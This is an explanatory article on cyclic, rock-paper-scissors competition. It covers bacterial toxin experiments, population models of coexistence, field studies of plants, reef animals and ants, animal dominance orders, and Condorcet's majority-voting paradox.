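The cycle exists only if resistance slows a strain's growth, but by less than making the toxin does. If resistance didn't slow growth, the sensitive strain would have no advantage over the resistant one. If resistance slowed growth more than making the toxin does, the producer would beat both of the other strains, and the three would form a hierarchy.

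In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested three such strains. They let two of the pairs compete for 24 hours and compared how often each strain doubled. The resistant strain doubled about 0.6 times as often as the sensitive strain in liquid and 0.7 times as often on plates. It doubled about 1.9 times as often as the producer in both settings. To test the producer against the sensitive strain, they instead put spots of colicin on a layer of sensitive bacteria. The toxin cleared large patches, which shows that it kills sensitive bacteria but not how quickly the producer would take over.

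They then grew all three strains together for a week, or about 66 generations, moving the bacteria to fresh food every day. In one set-up, the bacteria grew in shaken flasks. In another, they grew on plates, and the researchers pressed each plate onto sterile velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the velvet to transfer the bacteria in the same spatial pattern. The third set-up also used plates, but the researchers pressed the old plate onto the velvet several times at different angles to scramble the pattern.

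All three strains stayed abundant on the undisturbed plates. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, the sensitive and toxin-producing strains fell too low to detect, leaving only the resistant strain. Since the scrambled plates gave the same result as the flasks, mixing caused the other two strains to decline, not the liquid. Bäcker, Doekes and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial structure*, still use this experiment to illustrate how much the arrangement of microbes in space can change the outcome of their competition.

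In the flasks, the producer killed the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then outgrew the producer. These are two of the cycle's three contests. By then, the sensitive strain, the only one that could outgrow the resistant strain, was gone. The losses are not evidence against the cycle, because three competitors can form a cycle without all of them surviving.

On the undisturbed plates, photographs showed resistant patches advancing into toxin-producing ones, and toxin-producing patches advancing into sensitive ones. Resistant and sensitive patches looked too alike for the photographs to show sensitive patches advancing into resistant ones, so the researchers inferred this from the fact that the sensitive strain did not steadily decline. They stopped after a week because the sensitive strain was producing new resistant mutants, which would have changed the competition. Liao, Miano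 and colleagues (2020), in *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, object that a week is too short to tell whether the strains would have continued to coexist.

Liao and colleagues engineered a cycle in which all three strains make a toxin. Each is immune to its own toxin and to that of the strain it is supposed to kill:

| Strain | What its toxin does | Strain it kills | Time to eliminate it |
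|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | Stops protein production | Green | Less than 5 days |
| **Green** | Breaks down DNA | Blue | 6 days |
| **Blue** | Damages the cell membrane | Red | 7 days |

The researchers ran all three contests on the same kind of plate, with the colonies in the same grid. The strains also grew at similar rates on their own, so differences in growth don't explain which strain won. This experiment provides clearer evidence of a cycle than the 2002 experiment, though the researchers designed the cycle. It shows that bacteria can compete in this way, but it doesn't show that they often do so in nature.

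### Reef animals that overgrow one another

Sponges, sea squirts and bryozoans (colonies of tiny filter-feeding animals) compete for space on the undersides of coral plates by growing over one another. Jeremy Jackson and Leo Buss studied these communities in the 1970s, and Connolly and Muko (2003) credit them with reporting cycles of three species in which each consistently outcompetes the next. Jackson and Buss also suggested that toxins produced by some of these animals could cause such cycles. If a toxin harms only certain neighbours, a species can beat a strong rival and still lose to a weaker one.

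Other ecologists questioned how cyclic competition on the reefs was. Reanalysis of the data suggested that the species came close to forming a competitive hierarchy, although lower-ranked species often beat higher-ranked ones in individual encounters.

Russ (1982), in *Overgrowth in a marine epifaunal community*, looked for cycles in another community of animals living on an underwater surface. The major groups had a fairly clear order. Sea squirts did at least as well as sponges, sponges usually overgrew bryozoans, and bryozoans overgrew barnacles, worms and several other groups. The individual species did not fit a single order, and no species dominated all the others, but Russ found no cycles. In most of the apparent loops, A beat B and B beat C, but A and C did not differ significantly, which is intransitive but not a cycle.

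Pairs had no clear winner for two main reasons. Colonies often stopped where they met, with neither growing over the other. The larger colony also usually had the better chance, so either of the same two species could win, depending on the place.

The shape of the surface can matter as much as size. On a level surface, the bryozoan *Alcyonidium* overgrows another bryozoan, *Electra*. When researchers raised *Electra* by 1.6 millimetres where the colonies met, it won 15 of 16 encounters. According to Connolly and Muko, the angle of attack and the animals' physical condition can also decide an encounter.

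Connolly and Muko nevertheless consider the evidence for non-transitive competition particularly strong on coral reefs. Their claim covers both cycles and pairs of species in which the winner depends on the circumstances. There is good evidence that overgrowth often has no fixed winner, but much weaker evidence that three reef species beat one another in a cycle under the same conditions.

### What counts as proof

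To show that three competitors form a cycle, researchers have to measure all three contests and find a clear winner in each. "Beats" must also mean the same thing in each contest. Orange lizards win by force and yellow ones by stealth, but Sinervo and Lively could compare them because they measured access to females in every case.

The conditions must match too. Suppose the larger colony always wins on a reef. At one site, a diver sees a 10-centimetre colony of species A overgrow an 8-centimetre colony of B. At another, a 6-centimetre colony of B overgrows a 5-centimetre colony of C, and at a third, a 4-centimetre colony of C overgrows a 3-centimetre colony of A. The species appear to form a cycle, but colony size alone decided each contest.

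Sampling many colonies of each species would remove most such accidents, but three species can still form a real cycle on size alone if their colony sizes vary like the numbers on dice. That cycle would be weak, because the 62 per cent limit for three dice also applies here, as long as the sizes of the two colonies in an encounter are independent.

Each result must also be too lopsided to be easily explained by luck. If two species are evenly matched, one of them will win at least nine encounters out of ten only about 2 per cent of the time, but at least six out of ten about 75 per cent of the time. When the better species truly wins 60 per cent of encounters, a researcher needs about 200 of them to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out luck. A cycle needs three such results, and with 200 encounters for each pair, the chance of getting all three is about one half. Luck is a bigger problem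 when a researcher searches a large community for cycles and treats whichever species won more often in each pair as the better competitor. Twenty evenly matched species form 1,140 sets of three, and about 285 of those would look like cycles by chance.

When biologists know the mechanism behind a cycle, they can also try to change it and see whether the cycle changes. Liao and colleagues swapped the immunity genes in their bacteria so that each strain killed the one that had previously killed it. When they grew all three strains together, blue took over in both the original and reversed versions. Its last remaining opponent was the strain it was engineered to kill, which was red in the original version and green in the reversed one.

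## Does a cycle keep competitors from eliminating one another?

A cycle alone doesn't keep competitors from eliminating one another. In a hierarchy, the best competitor can eventually eliminate all the others. A cycle has no best competitor, so ecologists have often suggested that cycles help to keep nature diverse. But a single strain took over in most of the bacterial experiments above. Population models help to explain why, by showing that whether all the types survive depends mainly on how strongly each limits its own growth and how far individuals move.

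### The simplest model

Suppose that a population of fixed size contains three types, A, B and C, which meet at random. When an A meets a B, it may replace the B with another A. In the same way, B replaces C and C replaces A. Let a be the rate at which A beats B, b the rate at which B beats C, and c the rate at which C beats A. If x, y and z are the shares of A, B and C, they change at these rates:

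- A: x(ay − cz)
- B: y(bz − ax)
- C: z(cx − by)

Each type grows by what it wins from other types and shrinks by what it loses to them, so the model is zero-sum. *Heterogeneous network promotes species coexistence* (Nagatani, Ichinose and Tainaka, 2018) traces the model to work by Itoh in 1973.

The shares stop changing when ay = cz, bz = ax and cx = by. Shares in the proportions b to c to a satisfy all three equations, so

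x = b/(a + b + c), y = c/(a + b + c), z = a/(a + b + c)

This is a mixed equilibrium, in which each type's gains equal its losses. Each type's share depends on how strongly one of the other two types beats the other. A's share, for example, is proportional to the rate at which B beats C.

Oddly, a type can gain from having a weaker attack. If all three attack rates are 2, each type makes up a third of the population at equilibrium. If A's rate falls to 1, A and B each rise to 40 per cent and C falls to 20. This happens because A's weaker attack spares B, and B kills C, the only type that harms A.

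### Why types die out by chance

Nothing pulls this population towards its equilibrium. As the shares change, the quantity x^b · y^c · z^a stays the same, because its proportional growth rate is

b(ay − cz) + c(bz − ax) + a(cx − by) = 0

A population that starts away from the equilibrium therefore goes round a closed loop forever. C replaces A as the most common type, then B replaces C, and then A replaces B. The swings stay the same size, so mathematicians call the equilibrium neutrally stable.

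In a finite population, chance shifts the shares from one loop to another, and nothing shifts them back. Eventually one type dies out, and one of the remaining two then eliminates the other. When the three rates are equal, the first type dies out after about 0.62 × N rounds on average in a population of N individuals, where a round is long enough for each individual to meet one other (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2006, *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*).

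### Survival of the weakest

When the rates differ, the type with the weakest attack usually survives. Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues found this in simulations of populations larger than about 100 (*Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species*, 2008). They argue that the weakest type's chance of surviving approaches certainty as the population grows.

The equilibrium shares explain why. If A has the weakest attack, C has the smallest share, so C is the type most likely to die out by chance. In a large population, C can fall much lower than A or B. With 10,000 individuals and attack rates of 1, 2 and 2 for A, B and C, a loop that takes C down to one individual never takes A or B below about 65. Once C is gone, A faces only B, which it beats, even if slowly.

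In very small populations, the type that takes part in the fewest contests is the most likely to survive. With one individual of each type, A survives if B and C fight first, because B replaces C and A then beats B. The probability of this is b/(a + b + c), the same as A's equilibrium share. Berr and colleagues found that this pattern holds in populations of up to roughly 20 individuals.

The rule that the weakest survives doesn't carry over to longer cycles. *Stochastic evolution of four species in cyclic competition* (2012) proposes more generally that, with some exceptions, the prey of the weakest type's prey is the least likely to survive. Losing that type makes the weakest type safe in a cycle of three, where it is the weakest type's only enemy, but not in a cycle of four, where the enemy is a different type.

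Berr and colleagues use their result to explain why only the resistant strain survived in Kerr's flasks. By their estimate, the resistant strain had the weakest attack, since it outgrew the toxin producer by less than the sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one. But a flask holds billions of bacteria, and if the three strains attacked at equal rates, chance would take billions of rounds to eliminate one. The flasks lost two strains within a week. Very unequal rates could explain such a fast loss. If the producer killed 20 times as fast as the other two strains displaced their competitors, and all three started with equal shares, the model's first swing would reduce the sensitive strain to about two cells in a billion.

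The flask experiments also can't show whether the resistant strain won because it was the weakest. It might have won because it beats the producer, which had the strongest attack.

Liao and colleagues reversed their cycle of three toxin-producing strains to test these explanations separately. Red made the strongest toxin and blue the weakest, and tests in liquid cultures gave the same ranking as the paired contests on plates. In the original cycle, blue had the weakest toxin and was also red's enemy, so either explanation could account for its win. In the reversed cycle, red's enemy was green, but blue still won.

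This is good evidence for survival of the weakest, but it comes from few plates. The researchers ran each arrangement once at each starting density. They also mixed the original strains at random on plates at five densities. On one of these plates, all three strains were still alive when the experiment ended after 30 days. A small patch of green had survived red's first attack and later spread into areas held by blue.

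The weakest strain didn't always win in their simulations, which they ran 100 times for each setting. The strain with the middle toxin usually won when that toxin was nearly as weak as the weakest. When it was somewhat stronger, all three strains could coexist. The strain with the strongest toxin won only if it started at the centre of three rings, where the middle ring shielded it from its enemy.

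### When the swings grow

In the zero-sum model, the total population never changes. May and Leonard published a model in 1975 in which it can:

- dN₁/dt = N₁(1 − N₁ − αN₂ − βN₃)
- dN₂/dt = N₂(1 − βN₁ − N₂ − αN₃)
- dN₃/dt = N₃(1 − αN₁ − βN₂ − N₃)

N₁, N₂ and N₃ are the sizes of the three populations. A species growing alone levels off at a population size of 1. The numbers α and β measure how strongly each of its two rivals slows its growth, compared with its effect on itself, which is 1. If α is below 1 and β is above 1, species 1 beats species 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1.

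The model has an equilibrium at which each population is 1/(1 + α + β). What happens after a small disturbance depends on the sum of α and β:

- If α + β is less than 2, the swings die away and all three species survive.
- If it is exactly 2, the total settles at 1 and the species follow the closed loops of the zero-sum model.
- If it is more than 2, the swings grow, and the population comes ever closer to containing only one species at a time.

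To see why, suppose species 1 has almost taken over. Species 3, which beats it, grows at a rate of 1 − α, while species 2 shrinks at a rate of β − 1. If α + β is more than 2, species 2 shrinks faster than species 3 grows. When species 3 takes over, species 2 is therefore rarer than species 3 was at the start and needs longer to recover. With α = 0.8 and β = 1.3, the two rates are 0.2 and 0.3, so each species eventually stays dominant about 1.5 times as long as the one before. May and Leonard describe this as an ever-increasing cycle time.

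A species can become rarer forever in the equations without disappearing, but a real species dies out once its population falls below one, and the cycle collapses. This happens much sooner than in the zero-sum model because the swings grow even without random events.

All three species therefore survive in this model only if each limits its own growth more than its two rivals limit it on average, a condition that has little to do with the cycle itself. Park, Do and colleagues (2017) found something similar in *Emergence of unusual coexistence states in cyclic game systems* when they varied how strongly members of one species competed among themselves. As this competition increased, the number of surviving species went from one to three, and then to two.

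Immigration can also keep the cycle going. Gilpin pointed out in 1975 that if immigrants, or anything else, keep each of the three species from dying out, their populations must settle into regular swings.

Biologists are still finding systems in which both outcomes seem possible. *The value of a prophage-borne defense system in phage–phage competition* (Meir and Wingreen, 2026) modelled three viruses that live inside bacteria. Each virus protects its host from one of the other two, and together these protections form a cycle. Some bacteria in the model carried two of the viruses. When these bacteria grew fairly quickly, the swings in virus numbers died away and all three viruses survived. When they grew more slowly, the swings stayed large and each took longer than the last.

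### Space and movement

Kerr's three strains survived together only on plates where the researchers left the spatial pattern undisturbed. When individuals interact only with their neighbours, a type can disappear from one place while doing well in another. It can then spread back into places where the type it outcompetes has become common.

*Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2007) studied how much movement such a population can tolerate. In the simulations, each square of a grid was either empty or held one individual of three types. Individuals could kill a neighbour of the type they beat, reproduce into an empty neighbouring square, or move by swapping places with a neighbour. With thorough mixing, the swings in this model grow until only one type remains, as in May and Leonard's.

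When individuals moved little, all three types survived. They formed rotating spirals, with each type advancing into its prey while its enemy advanced from behind. The width of the spirals was proportional to the square root of mobility, measured as the share of the whole area that an individual explores in one generation, so a tenfold increase in mobility made the spirals about three times as wide.

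The spirals stopped fitting on the grid when the distance between successive waves reached about 0.8 of the grid's width. With equal rates of killing and reproduction, this happened at a mobility of about 0.00045 of the grid's area per generation. Above that mobility, two of the three types died out. Because the three types had equal rates, each was equally likely to survive.

Whether all three strains survive depends on how far individuals move compared with the size of their habitat. The same bacteria could lose two strains on a small plate and keep all three on a large one. Reichenbach and colleagues estimated that *E. coli* on a 10-centimetre plate would lose strains if their mobility exceeded about 500 square micrometres per second. Bacteria swimming through very soft gel can exceed 1,000, while firmer gel slows them down. The researchers proposed testing their prediction by varying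 the firmness of the gel.

Dividing a habitat can help competitors coexist even without spirals. Nagatani and colleagues modelled three patches, with individuals mixing thoroughly within each patch and moving at random between patches. When all three patches were linked to one another, the population kept cycling. When two were linked only to the third, the swings died away and all three types settled at steady numbers.

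### Many species

In their 2011 competitive network theory, the ecologists Stefano Allesina and Jonathan Levine extended the zero-sum model to any number of species. Plants compete for several resources, such as light and water, and a species that is good at getting one may be bad at getting another. If different resources decide different contests, the species can form many overlapping cycles.

*Higher-order interactions stabilize dynamics in competitive network models* (Grilli, Barabás and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the theory with a forest. Whenever a tree dies, two random seedlings compete for the gap, and the better competitor fills it. A species becomes more common if the species it beats make up more of the forest than those it loses to.

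If the five players in the first pairwise table were tree species, A would take over, since it beats all the others. Without A, species B, C and E would survive in a cycle. D beats E but loses to B and C, so it would die out.

If one species in each pair always wins, the number of surviving species in this model is always odd. To see why, suppose that several species are in equilibrium, and write their shares as the smallest possible whole numbers of trees. Each species beats as many trees as it loses to, so the other species' trees add up to an even number. Each species' own number is therefore odd if the total is odd, and even if the total is even. The numbers can't all be even, because we could then halve them, so they and their total must be odd. Odd numbers add up to an odd total only if there are an odd number of them.

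Grilli and colleagues show that the same holds when the better competitor only wins more often, except for finely tuned win rates that the slightest change would upset. They also report the probability that exactly k of n species survive when the winner of each pair is random. For odd k, it is

(number of ways to choose k species from n) / 2^(n−1)

With three species, the chance that only one survives is three in four, and the chance that all three survive is one in four. One in four is also the chance that three random results form a circular triad. On average, half of the species survive, however many there are at the start. With 50 species, the chance that one takes over the forest is about 1 in 11 trillion.

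Losing one species can cause others to die out. In the forest of B, C and E, losing B would leave C free to eliminate E. Allesina told UC Santa Barbara that even a rare species can be essential if it completes a loop.

But coexistence in this model is fragile. As with three species in a zero-sum cycle, the survivors' abundances follow closed loops, so chance would eventually eliminate all but one species. More seriously, Grilli and colleagues point out that the loops exist only if the species have matching birth and death rates. When they varied these rates by up to 10 per cent in simulations, the swings in abundance grew until one species took over.

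They found that a small change to the model can solve both problems. Three seedlings compete for each gap instead of two, and the winner of the first contest faces the third seedling. The equilibrium stays the same, but the population now returns to it after a disturbance. Suppose rock makes up half of a forest, and paper and scissors a quarter each. With two seedlings per gap, rock fills 50 per cent of the gaps and keeps its share. With three, it fills only 47 per cent, so the most common species declines. Small differences in birth and death rates no longer destroy coexistence, and chance takes much longer to eliminate a species. Real gaps often attract many seedlings, and ecologists had used two mainly because it made the mathematics easier.

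More recent work also casts doubt on the idea that large communities survive by cycling. Lechon Alonso and colleagues (2026) found that in large random communities of competitors, the surviving species settle at steady numbers and return to them after any disturbance that doesn't wipe out a species.

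## How common are cycles among species and in animal dominance orders?

Estimates of how common cycles are among species differ widely. *Intransitive competition is widespread in plant communities and maintains their species richness* (Soliveres, Maestre and colleagues, 2015) reported intransitive competition at more than 65 per cent of the dryland and grassland sites studied. *Intransitivity is infrequent and fails to promote annual plant coexistence* (Godoy, Stouffer and colleagues, 2017) found cycles in fewer than one in five sets of three plant species. Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted and what they compared it with. When researchers test pairs of species directly, they usually find fewer cycles than there would be if a coin toss decided the winner of each pair, and among some bacteria and polar sea animals they find almost none.

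### Inferring competition from abundance

In the 2015 study, Soliveres and colleagues inferred the pattern of competition from how abundant each plant species was at each site, rather than by testing plants against one another. Sites with more intransitive competition also had more species, which the researchers took as a sign that cycles help plants to coexist.

Godoy and colleagues object that the 2015 method ignores niche differences, which also help plants coexist by making each species limit its own growth more than it limits its neighbours'. Two species that root at different depths, for example, can share a meadow even if one would win a contest for the same water. A site where many species coexist because of niche differences could therefore look cyclic, and the link between cycles and the number of species could appear even if there were no cycles.

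The 65 per cent is also a share of sites, so we can't compare it directly with a share of triples. Even at a site with many species, one cyclic triple is enough to break the hierarchy.

### Eighteen plants in a California grassland

Godoy and colleagues measured competition directly. In 2011 and 2012, they sowed each of 18 annual plants among low to high densities of each of the others, and used the results to fit this model:

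N_i next year = (1 − g_i) s_i N_i + λ_i g_i N_i / (1 + Σ α_ij g_j N_j)

N_i is the number of seeds of species i. A share g_i of them germinate, and a share s_i of the rest survive in the soil, which gives the first term. The second term counts the new seeds. A plant of species i with no neighbours produces λ_i seeds, and α_ij measures how much each plant of species j reduces that number. The sum includes species i because plants also compete with their own kind.

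The researchers chose the winner of each pair in two ways. First, they calculated which species would displace the other if the two had no niche differences, and 126 of the 816 triples (15.4 per cent) were cycles. Second, they used the full model to predict which species would eliminate the other, and left out every triple with a pair that could coexist. Of the remaining triples, 18.9 per cent were cycles. Both figures are well below the 25 per cent expected if a coin toss decided each pair, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

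The cycles did little to help the plant species coexist. Godoy and colleagues checked all 261,972 combinations of three or more species. Only four, each with three species, had an equilibrium that would recover from a small disturbance, and only one of those four was a cycle. When the researchers adjusted the model to remove niche differences while keeping each winner's advantage, no combination had an equilibrium.

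May and Leonard's model helps to explain this result. Removing niche differences in the model means setting α × β to 1, and any two different positive numbers whose product is 1 add up to more than 2 (for example, 0.5 + 2 = 2.5). When the sum is more than 2, the swings grow until species start to die out. The grassland cycles were also very uneven, whereas a cycle stabilises a community best when each species beats the next by a similar amount. Godoy and colleagues measured each winner's advantage as a ratio, which ranged from 1.03 to about 65,000.

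This is good evidence that cycles don't explain why these plants coexisted, but weaker evidence about grasslands in general. The measurements come from one season in a fairly uniform plot, and the model predicted even less coexistence with the measured competition figures than with randomly shuffled ones. A more varied site would probably have larger niche differences, and might also have more cycles if the plants there compete for more resources.

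### The same share, compared with different benchmarks

Three years after the abundance study, Soliveres and a different team reported direct tests of competition in *Intransitive competition is common across five major taxonomic groups* (Soliveres, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018). They combined new and published experiments on 124 species, and each experiment tested every possible pair of its species. They generally divided each species' growth beside its rival by its growth alone, and counted the species with the higher result as the winner. For fungi from the United States, they instead recorded which species overgrew the other.

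| Group | Species | Tests per pair | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mosses** | 10 | 3 | 38.1% |
| **Vascular plants** | 20 | 1 | 18.8% |
| **Protists and a rotifer** | 11 | 6 | 16.4% |
| **Soil bacteria, poorer soil** | 6 | 1 | 5% |
| **Soil bacteria, richer soil** | 6 | 1 | 0% |

The result for vascular plants, 18.8 per cent, is almost the same as the higher of Godoy's two figures. One title calls cycles common and the other calls them infrequent because the two teams used different benchmarks. Soliveres and colleagues tested whether competition departed from a perfect hierarchy, in which the share would be zero, while Godoy and colleagues tested whether it differed from outcomes decided at random. Both results can be true, and Godoy and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a share below 20 per cent is high or low.

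Chance upsets alone can create cycles, so finding more than zero is weak evidence that competition is intransitive. The researchers grew each pair of vascular plants in only one pot. If the 20 species had a perfect order but the weaker species came out ahead in a quarter of the pots, the expected share of cycles would be 0.25 × 0.75, or 18.75 per cent, almost exactly the reported figure. This match doesn't prove that the cycles were accidents, but the experiment can't rule that out.

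To address this problem, Soliveres and colleagues repeated their analysis with a measure that gives narrow wins less weight. They found similar, if anything slightly higher, levels of intransitivity. The measure helps with near-ties, but with only one pot per pair, a large difference can also be due to chance.

The 38.1 per cent figure for mosses is also too high to come from a full count of circular triads. If every pair has a winner, ten species can form at most 40 such triads out of 120, or 33 per cent. The researchers must therefore have used a looser definition or left some triples out of the total. Mosses may still be unusually cyclic, but the exact figure isn't reliable.

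In the study, cycles were most common among species of similar rank, as expected whether the cycles are real or accidental. They became rarer when the researchers gave mosses extra nitrogen. One possible reason is that plants with ample nitrogen compete mainly for light, and competition for a single resource tends to produce a hierarchy.

How many cycles a study finds also depends on how it defines winning. A species that grows less well beside a rival may still survive there indefinitely, and Soliveres and colleagues note that studies based on long-term survival have generally found fewer cycles. But one of the studies they list, by Matías and colleagues in 2018, found that between 17 and 39 per cent of triples of annual plants were intransitive.

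### Communities with almost no cycles

The strongest evidence of hierarchies comes from bacteria. In *Emergent coexistence in multispecies microbial communities*, Chang, Bajić and colleagues (2023) separated the stably coexisting species of 12 laboratory communities. Each community had 3 to 10 species, and the team tested every pair, according to *Microbial communities are more than the sum of their parts*, an announcement from CNB-CSIC, the lead researcher's institute in Madrid. In most pairs, one species eliminated the other, and the results were strongly hierarchical.

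These experiments directly tested the idea that cycles maintain diversity, and CNB-CSIC reports that they ruled out a cycle in this community. A cycle is an obvious explanation when most pairs of species can't coexist but the whole community can. The best competitors in pairs also tended to be the most abundant species in the community.

Bryozoans, the colonial animals that overgrow one another on reefs, form clear hierarchies in polar seas. In *Competitive hierarchies in bryozoan assemblages mitigate network instability*, Koch, Neutel and colleagues (2023) recorded which colonies overgrew which in 30 Arctic and Antarctic communities of 5 to 11 species. All 30 had a perfect or nearly perfect hierarchy. Ice often scrapes these seabeds bare, a kind of disturbance ecologists already associated with hierarchies, so warmer reefs might differ.

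Koch and colleagues also used their observations to model whether each community would return to equilibrium after a small disturbance. None would, but the hierarchy didn't cause the instability. When they shuffled the strengths of competition, which weakened the hierarchy, the communities became less stable. In a hierarchy, a strong effect in one direction usually goes with a weak effect in the other. Two species that strongly harm each other are less stable, because whichever gains a small lead suppresses the other and gains more.

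### How species coexist without a cycle

*Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* (Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi, 2026) shows that indirect effects can let species coexist without a cycle, even if one would eliminate the other when only the two are present. A weak species may survive because a third species holds back the rival that would otherwise eliminate it.

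Three species are enough to show how this works. Suppose that their populations change at these rates:

- A: N_A(1 − N_A)
- B: N_B(1 − N_B − 0.5N_A)
- C: N_C(1 − N_C − 1.2N_B)

Without A, species B settles at a population of 1. A small population of C then shrinks at a rate of 0.2 (1 − 1.2 = −0.2) and dies out. When A is present, A settles at 1 and reduces B to 0.5, so C can grow and settles at 1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. All three species survive and return to these populations after a disturbance. A harms B and B harms C, but C harms neither, so there is no cycle.

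Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi simulated much larger communities, starting with 80 species. They assigned the effect of each species on every other at random and ran the simulation until the populations settled. When competition was strong and varied enough, most of the stable communities with at least three surviving species contained pairs that could not have coexisted alone. In a community of ten species, up to 60 per cent of pairs could be of this kind, close to the highest shares found in laboratory communities (60 to 70 per cent).

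Random interactions explain the coexistence but not the hierarchy. In the simulations, about a quarter of the triples in large communities were cycles, counting only triples in which every pair had a winner. In the laboratory experiments that Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi cite, the share was between 0 and 0.3 per cent. When they built a hierarchy into the simulated interactions, for example by having all the species compete for one resource while feeding on one another's waste, cycles became much rarer and coexistence remained about as common. Cycles therefore aren't necessary for coexistence, but the simulations don't establish which kind of hierarchy the real bacteria have.

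Indirect effects also make pairwise results a poor guide to which species will survive together. In a large community, one species can affect another through many chains of other species, and these effects can outweigh the direct one. Small errors in measuring each pair then add up. In one set of simulations with errors of about 10 per cent, only half of the combinations predicted to coexist could do so, and the share fell to 15 per cent in more sensitive communities.

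Some communities are much easier to predict. Granada Agudelo, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive interactions among rhizobia determine their symbiotic fitness*, studied nine strains of bacteria that live in the roots of *Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant. They infected seedlings with each of the 36 possible pairs and measured which strain became more abundant. Some repeats of the same pairing gave the opposite result, but overall the nine strains formed a perfect order, in which each strain beat every strain ranked below it. If a coin toss decided each pair, a perfect order would appear about once in 190,000 attempts. The ranking also held up well when six or eight strains shared a plant.

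Granada Agudelo and colleagues cite an earlier study of eight strains from another group of root bacteria, in which competition was mostly transitive, with some exceptions.

### Ants that may form a cycle only when flies arrive

A pairwise table describes competition only under the conditions in which it was measured. *Higher‐Order Interactions Can Promote Coexistence by Rewiring Intransitivities Into Competitive Networks* (Hajian‐Forooshani, Perfecto and colleagues, 2026) describes ants on a farm in Puerto Rico where the measured hierarchy doesn't match what happens on the trees.

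Once a month for two years, they put five tuna baits on each of 118 citrus trees. They checked the baits after 5 to 10 minutes and again after 45 to 60 minutes, and counted how often one species had replaced another. Four species were common, and the researchers treated the other 14 as a single group. The result was a strict hierarchy:

1. *Solenopsis invicta*, a fire ant
2. *Wasmannia auropunctata*
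3. *Technomyrmex difficilis*
4. *Monomorium floricola*
5. All other species

If coin tosses decided every contest among five competitors, they would still form a perfect order 12 per cent of the time. The researchers also counted even a slight advantage as a win, so the order alone is modest evidence. The three most common species gained and lost territory over the two years, whereas *Solenopsis* should take over the farm if the order were all that mattered.

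The likely explanation is small parasitic flies that attack *Solenopsis*. When the flies arrive, *Solenopsis* forages less, and other species can take its food. In one film, *Solenopsis* held a piece of hot dog against *Wasmannia* for almost two hours, until the flies appeared and *Wasmannia* took over. The flies typically take more than an hour to arrive, so the tuna tests usually ended too soon to show their effect.

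The researchers therefore added the flies to a model by reducing the rate at which *Solenopsis* displaced other ants and increasing the rate at which others displaced it. They then gradually strengthened this effect. *Solenopsis* first lost to *Monomorium*, near the bottom of the hierarchy, while still beating *Wasmannia*. Since *Wasmannia* beats *Monomorium*, the three formed a cycle. With a stronger effect, *Solenopsis* also lost to *Technomyrmex* and then to *Wasmannia*, which left *Wasmannia* at the top of a new hierarchy.

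The cycle depends on the order of these reversals. If *Solenopsis* had lost first to *Wasmannia*, directly below it, the two would have swapped places. It lost first to a species further down because of the displacement rates on the baits, and different rates could have produced no cycle.

In simulations of the surveyed plot, *Solenopsis*, *Wasmannia* and *Monomorium* kept cycling only when the flies' effect was of intermediate strength. Hajian‐Forooshani and colleagues did not measure that strength on the trees, so the cycle remains a prediction. They could test it by leaving the baits out for several hours and recording which ants held them before and after the flies arrived.

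### Dominance within animal groups

Within a group of animals, one individual dominates another if it usually wins their fights or makes the other back down. The best-known example of a dominance order is the pecking order of hens.

Cycles are rare in animal dominance orders. In 2015, the biologists Daizaburo Shizuka and David McDonald compared dominance tables published over the previous 80 years. Nearly all the groups, both wild and captive, had many consistent triples and very few cycles. DomArchive, a public collection released in 2022, contains more than 400 such datasets that other researchers can use to repeat this kind of comparison.

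Many dominance tables have gaps because observers never see some pairs of animals interact. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency requires a winner for every pair, so researchers have often filled the gaps at random, which creates false cycles. Suppose that a group has a perfect order but observers have no result for 40 per cent of its pairs. If a coin toss decides each of those, then on average 20 per cent of all pairs end up the wrong way round and 16 per cent of triples (0.2 × 0.8) are cyclic. In a large group, that would cut the coefficient from 1 to about 0.36, even though every observed result fits the order.

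In 2012, Shizuka and McDonald proposed counting only triples in which all three pairs had interacted. Their scale runs from 1, when none of these triples is a cycle, to 0, when 25 per cent are, the share expected if a coin toss decided the winner of each pair. In Godoy's set of 18 plant species, 15.4 per cent of triples were cycles, which would score about 0.38.

Leaving out incomplete triples avoids false cycles from coin tosses, but it can introduce another bias, because animals don't avoid one another at random. If low-ranking animals keep away from high-ranking ones, the complete triples will come mostly from animals of similar rank, and the group will look more cyclic than it is. If evenly matched animals avoid damaging fights with each other, the count will leave out the triples in which cycles are most likely.

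## How does majority voting produce cycles?

A group can have cyclic preferences even if each of its members has a perfectly consistent ranking. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published this discovery in 1785. The simplest example has three voters and three options:

| | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | ABC |
| **Voter 2** | BCA |
| **Voter 3** | CAB |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each option beats one rival two votes to one and loses to the other by the same score. This is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet's paradox. The princess's three suitors formed the same cycle, with traits in place of voters.

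The cycle is possible because each majority is a different pair of voters. Only voter 1 belongs to both the majority that prefers A to B and the majority that prefers B to C, so only voter 1 has to prefer A to C. The other two can consistently prefer C to A and outvote voter 1.

### Setting the order of votes

Committees and parliaments often vote on two options at a time and drop the loser. If the options form a cycle, whoever sets the order of votes can obtain any of the three outcomes:

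| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | **A** |
| A against C | C | C against B | **B** |
| A against B | A | A against C | **C** |

The option that enters last wins, because the only option that could beat it has already lost. LiCalzi gives the first of these orders as a way to favour A.

Voters who look ahead can change the result, but the chair still has power over it. In the first order, voter 2 can see that B would lose to A, voter 2's last choice, and so does better to vote for C, which then beats both B and A. A chair who expects this and wants A to win can hold the vote between A and C first. Voter 3 will then support A to stop B from winning the second vote.

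The order of the votes wouldn't matter if one option could beat every other option head to head. Such an option, called a Condorcet winner, wins its first vote and every vote after that.

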